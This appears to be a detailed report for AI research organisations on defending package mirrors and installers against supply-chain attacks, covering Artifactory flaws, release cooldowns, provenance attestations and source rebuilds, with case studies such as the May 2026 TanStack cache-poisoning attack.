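Some of the flaws undermined the purpose of a mirror. One could let an attacker without an account put untrusted package content in the mirror's store. Another let a user with few privileges alter the stored metadata, which installers use to find available versions and their locations. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two flaws that allowed attackers to poison metadata across repositories. Several others let a user make Artifactory contact addresses it was never meant to reach, which matters a great deal if the mirror is the only machine on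 a network with a route to the internet.

The critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329, could give administrator rights to anyone who could connect to a mirror with default settings, even without an account. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), the official record, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. JFrog released the fix on Friday 28 August, and by the following Tuesday the security company watchTowr had reported attacks, according to SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*.

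The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, and two more Artifactory flaws on 11 September. CISA had already listed a fourth in August, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026).

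JFrog fixed the mirrors it hosts for customers, but companies that run their own had to install the update themselves. An AI developer with an isolated research network may well run its own. TecnoAndroid's *JFrog Artifactory sotto attacco* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that between 49% and 62% of the Artifactory servers it could reach had at least one of three exploited flaws. Updating also doesn't remove attackers who have already got in, since they could keep using any long-lived token they had created or SSH key they had added.

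### Limiting the damage from a compromised mirror

A company can't expect to install every update before an attack, so it also has to limit what a compromised mirror can do. One way is to run separate mirrors for networks that need different levels of trust. Ruth's laptop could use one, the cluster that loads model weights another, and machines that run untrusted code a third. An attacker who compromises the mirror for untrusted code then can't use it to send files to the cluster.

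Artifactory can support this arrangement, because one Artifactory server can fetch from another, and an administrator can set a mirror to serve only the copies it already holds. But if the cluster's mirror accepts everything from the laptops' mirror without checking, an altered file will reach the cluster's mirror too. The company needs to keep its own list of hashes where neither mirror can change it. Ruth's installer can use the same list to reject any file altered since the company approved it. Experts quoted by SC Media also recommend checking signatures and provenance attestations outside the mirror.

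Ordinary users also shouldn't be able to reach the mirror's administrative functions. Researchers' machines only need to download packages, so a gateway in front of the mirror can forward download requests and drop everything else. Administrators can connect through a separate network. Disabling anonymous access is also sensible, but it isn't enough by itself, because one of the flaws on CISA's list let a caller without an account get an internal token from Artifactory even when anonymous access was off.

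A gateway won't stop every attack, because some of the flaws that made Artifactory contact unintended addresses required only read access to a repository. The mirror's own outgoing traffic should therefore also be limited to the registries it serves. A separate firewall should enforce this, since an attacker with administrator rights on the mirror could change any limit set there. The list of permitted addresses is short for PyPI and PyTorch's indexes, but Git installs make the limit much harder to keep tight, because anyone can put files on GitHub.

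Each additional mirror is another server to update, and a library Ruth used on her laptop in the morning may be missing from the cluster in the afternoon. OpenAI made a similar trade-off after its incident, when it tightened its infrastructure settings "at the cost of research velocity".

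## How much does it help to wait before installing new releases?

Like an allowlist of exact versions, a release delay (also called a cooldown) makes Ruth wait for new versions, but nobody has to review them. With a seven-day delay, she will usually get a slightly older version instead of an error message.

When pip added an option to skip recent releases, the programmer Simon Willison tried it with his own tool, LLM. He had released version 0.31 three days earlier, so when he asked pip for a version at least four days old, he got 0.30.

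The delay matters only when an installer has to choose a version. Many projects keep a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package they use, so each install fetches the same files. The security consultant Schneider points out in *Dependency cooldowns* (2026) that a delay has no effect on these installs. It protects Ruth when she adds a library, updates the lock file or types a quick install command outside any project.

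### Where to set the delay

An organisation can set the delay on each laptop, in an update bot or on its package mirror. Most of the laptop settings are recent. According to Nesbitt's comparison of package managers, five JavaScript installers added a delay setting within six months.

| Tool | What it does | When the delay became available | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Proposes updates to a project's dependencies | July 2025 | Three days, since July 2026 |
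| pnpm | Installs JavaScript packages | September 2025 | One day, since version 11 |
| uv | Installs Python packages | December 2025 | Off |
| pip | Installs Python packages | April 2026 | Off |
| npm | Installs JavaScript packages | February 2026 | Off |

The Python dates are for rolling delays, such as "nothing newer than three days". Both installers could already ignore everything published after a fixed date, which is useful if Ruth wants to repeat an old experiment with the packages of the time. As a security rule, a fixed date soon becomes a nuisance because somebody has to keep moving it forward.

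An update bot checks for newer versions of a project's dependencies and proposes changes for the developers to accept. GitHub announced an optional delay for its bot, Dependabot, on 1 July 2025 (*Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age*, 2025) and made three days the default on 14 July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects can change the delay or opt out, and it doesn't apply to security updates. It also has no effect when Ruth types an install command herself.

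A mirror can apply the delay to everyone at once by leaving new versions out of the list it sends to installers. Nesbitt describes a public server for Ruby packages, gem.coop, that holds back new releases for 48 hours this way. With such a mirror, Ruth's laptop and the CI servers need no delay settings of their own, as long as the network blocks direct downloads from the public registry.

A mirror can also break the delay setting on a laptop, because the installer needs each file's upload time and some mirrors don't pass it on. In that case, Schneider reports, pip ignores the delay without warning. By contrast, uv needed an exemption before it would install packages without upload times, according to *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), the security company Semgrep's account of introducing delays for its own developers. An administrator should test the rule by requesting a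 package released that morning.

The waiting period also has to be counted from the date a release was published. Nesbitt found that for GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the code behind a version tag, so it can treat a release from yesterday as months old. A similar rule for Python packages would not have helped against the malicious PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2, which appeared on PyPI six weeks after the project created the tag. Using PyPI's upload times avoids this problem.

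### How long malicious releases stay available

PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 after 2 hours and 32 minutes, and people had downloaded them more than 119,000 times by then. The malicious Telnyx releases three days later were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Anyone who waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks.

PyPI also used the 119,000 LiteLLM downloads to estimate how many people install whatever is newest. The library normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so roughly 258,000 would be expected in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that. PyPI gives the share as 40–50% and concludes that these installs were unpinned, meaning not tied to a particular version.

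This is a rough estimate. The attack happened on a Tuesday, and if people install more software on working days than at weekends, the true share was lower. Download counts also don't measure how many people were affected, since one CI server may fetch the same package many times a day, while one copy on a company mirror may reach hundreds of people.

Two other sources give exposure times. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) is a talk by an engineer at Semgrep. The monitoring company Datadog published *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) in response to the attack on axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week.

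| Attack | Approximate exposure | Three-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| axios, March 2026 | 3 hours | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Second Shai-Hulud wave, November 2025 | 3 days | Borderline | Blocks it |
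| torchtriton, December 2022 | 5 days | Fails after the third day | Blocks it |
| xz, 2024 | 5 weeks | Fails | Fails |

Dreizler gives 40 minutes for LiteLLM, citing the project's own notice. PyPI's longer figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The difference doesn't change the outcome for either delay.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, where a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. GitHub chose three days to balance safety against delaying updates. Three-day and seven-day delays give different results in two rows of the table, which is a reason to prefer a week where researchers can easily get exemptions.

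### Woodruff's count of ten attacks

Much of the enthusiasm for delays goes back to a November 2025 blog post by William Woodruff. He examined ten attacks and found that eight gave attackers a window of less than a week. A 14-day delay would have stopped all but one, according to a passage quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), a blog post that disputes his conclusion.

The sample is small, with only ten attacks, all of them well known. It also leaves out undiscovered attacks, since nobody can measure the window of an attack that is still running, so it probably makes attacks look shorter than they are.

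A short window also doesn't prove that a delay would have worked. One of the ten was the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a ready-made step for GitHub's CI service. The attackers pointed existing version tags at malicious code, as they later did with Trivy, so projects that referred to the step by its tag ran the code without installing a new version. Dreizler puts that window at one day, but a delay on new versions would not have protected those projects.

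The more basic objection is that the attackers Woodruff studied had no reason to plan around a delay, because few people used one. Insanitybit argues that nobody knows how they would have behaved if everyone had. Woodruff faced the same criticism on a programmers' forum, where he had posted the article as yossarian. He appears to have replied in that thread, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, accepting that the method is biased but adding that he would have considered even half the measured benefit a sign of an extremely good defence, given how few drawbacks a delay has.

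That seems a reasonable way to read the count. The 80% describes past attacks, and the future figure could be much lower with the delay still being worthwhile.

### Who has adopted a delay

By April 2026, few projects had adopted Dependabot's cooldown option. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,462 of GitHub's 10,000 most popular repositories that were active and used Dependabot. In the ten months after the option appeared, 135 of them, or about 9%, adopted it.

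Of the 92 delay adoptions with a motive the researchers could identify, 83 involved security. In 43 cases the immediate reason was a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor. The most common period was seven days, used in 64% of the configurations with a general delay.

No project dropped the delay completely. Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, removed it from three repositories while investigating why Dependabot had stopped proposing updates, and later restored it. Some projects lengthened their delay from three or four days to seven, and none shortened theirs.

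This suggests that maintainers find the delay easy to live with, but they chose it themselves, and it held back only a bot's proposals, so they could still install new versions by hand. A delay that Ruth's employer imposes on every install would probably annoy people more. The study measured adoption, not whether the delay stopped any attacks, and it ended before GitHub made three days the default.

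### Two laptops at OpenAI

OpenAI had decided to use a release delay before the TanStack attack, but two of its employees' machines didn't have it yet.

After the axios attack at the end of March 2026, OpenAI sped up several defences, including a minimum release age in the settings of its package installers and software to check where new packages came from. It introduced them in stages. On 11 May, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions in about six minutes, according to Schneider.

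OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware was installed on two employees' devices. It reached a small number of internal code repositories that the two employees could use, and it took some credentials from them. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data or intellectual property, or misused the credentials.

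The clean-up was still large. OpenAI isolated the machines, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm. It also replaced its certificates, so everyone who used its Mac apps had to update them by 12 June.

OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. That is the company's own judgement, but it is probably right, because the malicious versions were at most hours old. The weakness was in the rollout. Settings on each laptop protect only the laptops that have received them, and two laptops without them were enough to let the malicious versions in.

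Semgrep also took months to cover its repositories, although it is a much smaller company. It started in late March, turned to other work and resumed a couple of months later. Setting the delay on the mirror avoids this slow rollout, because the rule applies on the same day to every machine that installs through the mirror.

### Security fixes and stale software

A delay holds back good releases as well as bad ones, and some of the good ones fix flaws that attackers are already using. JFrog fixed the critical flaw in its Artifactory mirror on a Friday, and attacks were reported by the next Tuesday, so a seven-day wait for a fix like that would be dangerous.

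Security updates are usually exempt from the delay, as they are by default in Dependabot and a similar bot, Renovate. Nesbitt notes that Dependabot also switches off the delay in pnpm and Yarn for these updates, because the installer would otherwise block the version the bot had just proposed.

Insanitybit points out that someone who controls a package could abuse the exemption by publishing a malicious version and registering a vulnerability in the previous one, so that the malware looks like an urgent fix. Someone replied in the forum thread that a maintainer has to approve a security advisory on GitHub, which makes this harder unless the attacker has taken over the maintainer's account. That requirement offers little reassurance, because the people who attacked LiteLLM in October were using the accounts of three engineers.

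A safer exemption covers only one version and is granted after somebody has read the advisory and checked that the fix is real. This takes a few minutes, but urgent fixes are rare enough for a company to manage it. The greater risk may be that nobody notices an urgent fix. Schneider says he repeatedly finds teams that turn on a delay, assume they are safe and pay less attention to security advisories.

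Running old software also has security risks. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, cite earlier research which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. This is a correlation, and neglected software probably has other faults too. It is also weak evidence about a seven-day delay, which puts Ruth only a week further behind if she updates regularly.

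Sharma and colleagues were more worried about coding agents, AI programs that write and run code and choose libraries as they go. They gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, and counted how often the agents declared a version older than the latest. In runs that used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an older version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. Both declared older versions in every task involving GitHub Actions, where they relied on memory, but never for Python packages, where they mostly used an installer that looked up the latest version.

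Their remedy, YUL, blocks an outdated version and tells the agent to use the newest one. This worked in 93% of the outdated Opus runs and 96% of the DeepSeek runs. But YUL checks against the registry's latest release, so if that release has just been compromised, YUL could direct the agent to the malicious version. An organisation that also requires a waiting period has to make YUL look for the latest version that is old enough, for example by having it query the mirror instead of the public registry.

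### Who would find the malware if everyone waited?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that a delay works only because other people install new releases and get hacked. He considers waiting neither sensible nor moral as a rule for everyone. Commenters in the forum thread on Woodruff's article raised the more practical problem that if everyone waited three days, the malware might be discovered three days later.

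The two PyPI attacks in March are a small test of this. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. One early victim noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed his machine. The reports about Telnyx came from researchers PyPI trusts, so detection did not depend on a victim complaining.

The researchers were slower, though. They first reported the Telnyx attack after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine took nearly two hours more. That is still a small part of a three-day wait. Two attacks are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that professional scanning finds crude malware in time even without early users falling victim to it.

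Security companies also have a reason to keep looking for attacks, since being the first to find one is good advertising. Their scanners download new releases immediately. Plenty of other users also install releases early for now. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

Waiting helps less against subtle malware. According to the forum thread, the person who discovered the backdoor in the compression tool xz was running a test version of the Debian operating system and noticed that remote logins had become slow. If nobody ran new software early, lucky discoveries like this would stop.

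Paterson would prefer the registry to delay new releases for everyone. Releases would sit in a public queue for a few days, where scanners could examine them, volunteers could test them and maintainers would be told that their project was about to publish something. Debian already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also cover people who have never heard of release delays. A company mirror with a delay does much the same for one company's staff, but it doesn't warn the maintainer.

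### Attackers who outwait the delay

An attacker who expects users to wait seven days before installing a release can write malware that does nothing for ten days. Datadog and GitHub both acknowledge this but still recommend delays.

Two companies argue against relying on a delay. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls a delay a bet that somebody else will find the malware in time, and says that a package's age is weak evidence that it is safe. ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns* predicts that attackers will routinely wait too. Both companies sell alternatives, such as Sonatype's Firewall, which analyses new releases and holds back suspicious ones. Their argument is still sound, and Sonatype accepts that a short delay can be a reasonable safety net. Datadog and Semgrep also sell security products, but the delay they recommend is a free feature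 of the installer.

Attackers also take a risk by waiting, because dormant code gives scanners and maintainers more time to notice it. The release may look odd from the first hour, as the Lightning uploads did when the project's repository showed no matching activity. Scanners can trigger the hidden code by running the package on a machine with a false date, though the forum thread describes malware that avoids this by getting the true date from the internet.

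Much of the malware that has spread quickly so far was not subtle. A delay stops the simple attacks, in which one stolen token leads to thousands of stolen credentials within two hours. It does much less against someone like the xz attacker, who spent years earning the project's trust. It does nothing when attackers move an existing tag to different code, as they did again in June 2026 with 23 tags of a popular GitHub Actions step, according to Schneider. Projects can protect themselves from that by referring to code by its commit hash instead of a tag.

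Insanitybit would rather spend the effort on limiting what packages can do. An installer could run a package's setup code without access to the user's files or the network, so malicious setup code would have nothing to steal, however new the release was. This wouldn't protect Ruth from code that runs when she loads the library, as the Lightning malware did, unless her programs ran under similar limits. These limits take effect at a later stage of an attack than a delay does, so there's no reason to choose only one.

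### What a researcher needs on the first day

For most of Ruth's libraries, waiting a week makes no difference. She doesn't need a new version of a plotting tool the day it comes out, and Semgrep reports that its one-week delay caused very little friction. But Semgrep is a software company, and an AI researcher has more reasons to want new releases.

Ruth may need a new release right away, such as a library version that can run a newly published open model, a fix for a bug that is spoiling her experiment, or the PyTorch nightly build that has the only version of a feature she wants to test. She also needs her colleagues' internal packages as soon as they are ready. Semgrep exempted its internal packages from the delay because developers would otherwise have had to wait a week for each other's work.

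Tanaka and colleagues found similar exceptions in the few projects that had any. Maintainers exempted packages from their own organisation, security-critical libraries such as those for cryptography, and a component that was delaying their CI.

uv lets Ruth make an exception for a single package while the delay continues to cover the rest. There are two ways to do it, and they fail differently if she forgets about them.

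She can switch the delay off for that package. This suits internal packages, but for a public one it also allows every later release to be installed on its first day. If she had exempted LiteLLM in February to get a new feature, the delay would not have protected her in March.

Ruth can instead set a cut-off date for the package, as Semgrep did for one its developers had installed less than a week earlier. uv then accepts only releases up to that date. If she forgets to remove the date, she is safe from later malicious releases but also stops receiving fixes.

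pip's override is blunter. PyPI suggests setting the delay to zero days for one command and naming the exact version. But the setting applies to everything that the command installs, including any dependencies that came out the same morning. The attackers who compromised axios put their malware in a newly added dependency, so this is a real risk. With uv, Ruth may hit the opposite problem, because a new release often needs other new packages, and she then has to exempt each of them before the installation works.

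Semgrep treats the delay as a safe default rather than a strict rule, and lets its developers manage their own exemptions. That may be too lenient for a team near model weights. But if the mirror enforces the delay, Ruth can't change it herself and must again file a ticket and wait for an administrator, which the delay was meant to avoid.

A form on the mirror could let a researcher release one exact version as soon as it passed an automatic malware scan, and record who asked for it and why. She would wait a few minutes instead of a week. The remaining risk would be limited to the few new versions that somebody needed that day, and if one of those versions turned out to be malicious, the security team would know which machines to check.

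## What does a provenance attestation prove about a package?

A provenance attestation proves which repository and build process a file came from, so a mirror can block files that came from anywhere else. Release delays and allowlists don't show who built a file, because they check only a version's age or a package's name. When PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 appeared on PyPI, Ruth could have found that the project had planned such a version, but her installer couldn't tell that the file had bypassed the project's release process. An attestation can reveal this, but it doesn't prove that the code is safe. In May 2026, attackers published malware with valid attestations.

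### How a project signs a release

PyPI used to accept PGP signatures, which maintainers made with their own private keys. Anyone checking a signature had to know which public key belonged to the maintainer, and PyPI had no way of finding out. It stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023, after an investigation found that most could not be matched to a key or otherwise verified (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024, *PEP 740*).

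PEP 740 is the standard for publishing attestations with Python packages. It replaces the maintainer's key with the identity of the CI server, which PyPI already has on record from Trusted Publishing. To set up Trusted Publishing, a maintainer specifies once on PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the project.

Suppose the maintainers of a plotting library release a new version.

1. GitHub runs the project's release workflow on a CI server and issues an identity token, a short-lived message that identifies the repository, the workflow and the branch.
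2. The server sends this token to a certificate authority called Fulcio, part of the signing project Sigstore. Fulcio returns a signing certificate for that identity, which lasts about ten minutes, according to the conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*.
3. The server writes a statement containing the file's name and hash, and signs it with a key that it then discards.
4. A public log called Rekor records the signature. The log only allows additions, so an unexpected signature stays visible.
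5. The server uploads the file and the attestation. PyPI checks the signature and rejects the upload if the check fails. PyPI's *Attestation internals* explains that the signer should also match the project's Trusted Publisher.
6. Ruth's installer or mirror can download both and repeat the check.

In the last step, the checker confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that the signature is valid, and that the name and hash match the downloaded file. It must also confirm that the certificate belongs to the right publisher. Otherwise it would accept a properly signed file from someone else's repository.

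Maintainers who use Trusted Publishing on GitHub have to do little to create attestations. The official publishing step has created them by default since version 1.11.0, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024).

### The SLSA build levels

The quality of an attestation depends on the system that produced it. SLSA, a framework for software supply-chain security, grades build systems by how hard it is to make them produce misleading provenance.

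| Level | What the build system has to do | How an attacker could still get a bad file attested |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Produce provenance | Write false provenance |
| Build L2 | Run on a hosted service that signs the provenance | Interfere with the project's build |
| Build L3 | Also isolate builds from one another and from the signing key | Get malicious code into the source or the build instructions |

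SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that isolation at the third level (L3) means one build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, reach the build service's secrets, or affect the environment of a later build. Users of an L3 package therefore trust the build service rather than every developer who can influence the project's build, whom they must trust at L2.

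On GitHub, a project currently reaches L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow. GitLab reaches L3 by generating the provenance after the build finishes, outside the job that ran the project's code.

### A rule for the mirror

A mirror shouldn't accept a file just because it has a valid attestation, since an attacker can easily get one for a repository of their own. The rule has to contain the expected source. For an invented plotting library called Quillplot, it might read:

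> Accept a Quillplot file only if it has a valid attestation for its exact hash from the release workflow on the main branch of the Quillplot project's own repository.

It's safer for the mirror to record a package's expected source when an administrator first approves it than to copy the source from the Trusted Publisher details that PyPI publishes with each file's attestations. Somebody who took over a maintainer's PyPI account might be able to register a different repository, and the new attestations would match the new details. With the source recorded, the mirror can hold back any release from a different one, though there will be false alarms because projects sometimes move or rename a workflow.

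The rule can't work for a project that has never published attestations. An employer could refuse every such project, but Ruth would lose good libraries because of how their maintainers upload files. A more practical policy accepts these projects under other controls, such as a release delay or approval of exact versions. Once a project starts publishing attestations, the mirror should refuse any later release without one. PyPI suggested this after the Ultralytics attack, with tools recording a package's "expected" provenance so that a missing attestation is noticeable at installation.

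As with a release delay, the mirror can hide a rejected version, so that Ruth gets the previous one.

The check should run on a separate server from the mirror. Woodruff and colleagues point out that a dishonest package index could change or omit attestations as easily as it could change packages, and so could a mirror that an attacker controls. A separate server with its own list of expected sources would detect altered or missing attestations. It could then sign a single result for each file, which SLSA calls a Verification Summary Attestation, so that Ruth's installer has only one signature to check per file.

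### Releases with a stolen token

The Ultralytics compromise is the clearest test of the rule, because the attackers used both the project's workflow and an old token. PyPI had launched attestations only three weeks earlier, on 14 November (PyPI, 2024).

The first malicious releases had valid attestations, and the rule would have accepted them. The attestations still helped investigators by showing that the files had come through the project's workflow and not from a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or added during the build, which led investigators to the build cache.

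Jocher, speaking for Ultralytics, said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to Socket, Woodruff disagreed because the project's workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. The difference matters to anyone relying on the rule because PyPI could fix a flaw that allowed a bypass, whereas here the system had worked as designed on a build that somebody had tampered with.

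The attackers uploaded the second round with the old token and without attestations, so a mirror that had recorded attestations for earlier releases would have blocked it.

The rule wouldn't have helped against the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases of March 2026. PyPI's attestations depend on Trusted Publishing, which neither project had adopted yet, so a mirror had no expected source to record and a release without an attestation looked normal. The same was true of PyTorch Lightning in April.

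A mirror that refused everything without an attestation would have stopped all three attacks, but it would also have refused every genuine release of those libraries. Ruth's team would probably have asked for an exception for LiteLLM long before March. Unless that exception covered only exact versions, it would have let the malicious releases in.

Since LiteLLM switched to Trusted Publishing, the rule can catch a direct upload made with a stolen PyPI token. It probably would not have caught the October attack, because the attackers used engineers' accounts to run the project's own release pipeline, so the repository and workflow would have been the expected ones.

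The rule is more reliable against impostors. SLSA describes L2 provenance as effective against dependency confusion, because an attacker who registers a look-alike package can't produce provenance from the genuine repository. If attestations had existed in 2022, a rule that accepted only files from PyTorch's repository would have rejected that year's fake torchtriton package.

### The TanStack attack, 11 May 2026

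TanStack published its own account on the day of the attack, written by Tanner Linsley and reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. The attacker did not steal a maintainer's password or an npm token. (All times here are UTC.)

On the morning of 11 May, an outside attacker proposed a change to TanStack's router library on GitHub. The project's ordinary tests waited for a maintainer's approval because the attacker was a new contributor, but a check that measured the size of the built code started automatically. The check's trigger, which PyPI warns maintainers to avoid, runs with the project's own privileges. The check built the proposed code, so the attacker's code ran inside TanStack's CI.

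That workflow's author had seen the danger and given the job read-only permissions. Those permissions didn't cover the build cache, so the job could still write to it, and the release workflow used the same cache. At 11:29 the job saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry containing the attacker's files, under the label that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all the changes from the proposal and closed it, but the poisoned cache entry remained.

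Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged a legitimate, unrelated fix, which started the release workflow, and the workflow restored the poisoned cache. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But Trusted Publishing requires a release workflow to be able to request identity tokens, and the attacker's code took one from the CI server's memory and used it to publish to npm directly. Another merge a minute later set off a second round of publishing. By 19:26 the attacker had published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages.

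An outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from that post. npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm to withdraw most of the versions. Linsley writes that this added hours during which people could still install the malware. Users were exposed for much longer than the roughly 20 minutes detection took, though a three-day release delay would still have protected them.

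TanStack also learned that once a project has set up Trusted Publishing, any code that runs in the release workflow can get permission to publish, and nobody reviews the individual release. PyPI recommends requiring a human review on GitHub, which Trusted Publishing supports.

### Valid attestations on malicious files

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the attestation of one malicious version, which correctly lists the TanStack router repository, the release workflow, the main branch and the workflow run number. The Quillplot rule, rewritten for TanStack, would have accepted all 84 versions. According to SLSA, a check for the expected builder would also have passed.

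Kurmi, of StepSecurity, called the attack the first documented npm worm (malware that spreads by itself) to produce packages with valid attestations, and said the attestations met SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project agrees that they were valid but disputes the level. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the attack violated all three isolation requirements for Level 3. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the Level 3 requirements do forbid the cache poisoning used in the attack.

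An employer could respond by accepting only files from L3 build systems. That would have blocked the TanStack releases and every other npm package that relies on the built-in provenance. The rule might be reasonable for the few libraries installed on machines that load model weights, but it would let Ruth install very little on her laptop.

An attestation also covers only the file it was made for, not that file's dependencies. The attackers added a dependency to each TanStack package, which npm fetched directly from GitHub and which started the malware. The dependency's code was in the attackers' copy of the TanStack repository, but its address appeared to belong to TanStack because GitHub makes code in a copy reachable through the original's address. A network that blocked direct installs from GitHub would probably have stopped the malware from starting, even if the mirror had accepted the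 package.

Another warning sign was that one of the malicious packages was 3.7 times as large as the clean version when unpacked. Both workflow runs had also ended in failure, and a failed run shouldn't publish anything. According to SLSA, standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run succeeded, but the attestation contains the run's number, so a mirror could look up the result. It would have to wait for the run to finish, since the first malicious versions appeared eight seconds before their run ended, but this would add no delay for a mirror that already holds back new releases.

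Linsley considers the test failures lucky. If the attacker's code hadn't broken the tests, the runs could have succeeded, and this check would have passed too.

SLSA's newest version also has a Source Track, which records whether a change to the source code went through review. It is meant to guard against malicious code being merged into the project, so it would not have exposed the TanStack releases, which started from genuine merged fixes. It would also be a weak defence against the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers controlled the approver's account.

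### AI libraries in the same wave

The malware spread by publishing infected versions of its victims' own packages. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The affected packages included Guardrails AI, a Python framework for adding safety checks to AI applications, and the official JavaScript and Python libraries for Mistral AI's models. Kurmi's list also includes ml-toolkit-ts, a machine-learning toolkit for JavaScript developers.

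Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to a developer's infected device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The malicious versions of its npm packages did not work because their loader pointed to a file that didn't exist. The malicious Python release, mistralai 2.4.6, was available for about three hours. The malicious version of Guardrails AI's package, 0.10.1, was on PyPI for about two hours before researchers identified it, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026).

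SafeDep reports that neither Python release came from its project's release workflow. If so, they resembled the LiteLLM releases of March more than the TanStack ones, and a mirror that had recorded attestations for earlier versions would have blocked them.

The Guardrails AI case is less clear. Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, reports that the attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several of the project's repositories. The release could have had a valid attestation if one of those workflows published it. A rule that specified only the repository might then have accepted the release, but one that also specified the release workflow could still have blocked it.

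### Who checks the attestations

PEP 740 doesn't require projects to publish attestations or require installers to verify them, so Ruth can't assume that pip checked a package just because PyPI displays an attestation for it. An administrator can test whether attestations are being verified by setting the expected repository to a wrong one and trying to install the package. If the installation succeeds, the setting isn't being enforced.

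The projects hit by token theft in 2026 are a biased sample for estimating how many machine-learning libraries publish attestations, because a stolen token works only against projects that still accept tokens. Trail of Bits tracks attestation adoption across PyPI on a public dashboard, *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

An employer needs to know what share of the packages its own researchers use have attestations, more than it needs the share for all of PyPI. An administrator can list the most-used packages from the mirror's download records and check which have attestations. The GPU builds from PyTorch's own indexes may have none, because PEP 740 allows an index to serve attestations but doesn't require it to. Those builds run on the same machines as the model weights, so they are the first candidates for approval by exact version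 and hash.

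## What does rebuilding packages from source add, and what does it cost?

Rebuilding a package from source doesn't rely on the project's own build process, so it could have protected Ruth from the poisoned TanStack releases. Building the same code on another machine, without TanStack's cache, should have produced a clean package.

### From source code to package

Suppose Ruth's employer rebuilds Quillplot, the invented plotting library.

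1. A build server finds Quillplot's repository and the commit (the saved state of the code) that belongs to the release.
2. It downloads that code instead of the package file on PyPI.
3. It works out which build tools the project used and installs them in a clean environment.
4. It builds the package.
5. It either puts its own file on the mirror or compares it with PyPI's file and lets that one through if they match.

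If the mirror serves the rebuilt file, Ruth never runs the published one, and the two don't have to match. But the rebuilt file usually has a different hash, so if Ruth copies a lock file from another lab's repository, her installer will reject the employer's version of Quillplot. The project's attestation won't cover that version either. The mirror can avoid both problems by serving the published file and using the rebuilt one only for comparison, but then somebody has to explain every mismatch.

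Finding the commit a release was built from can be hard. Somebody may have moved the release's tag, as Trivy's attackers did, so the server should record the commit's hash. An attestation can also point to the wrong commit. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes a rebuild of version 1.5.2 of the testing library freezegun. The attestation pointed to the commit that had started the release process, but a later commit had updated the version number, so the rebuild succeeded but produced version 1.5.1.

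### Why two honest builds differ

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) defines a build as reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Most Python packages don't meet this definition, for harmless reasons. Files inside a package may carry the build time or appear in a different order. The build tool also writes its own name and version into the package. Each package contains a list of its files' hashes, so a trivial change in one file alters the list too.

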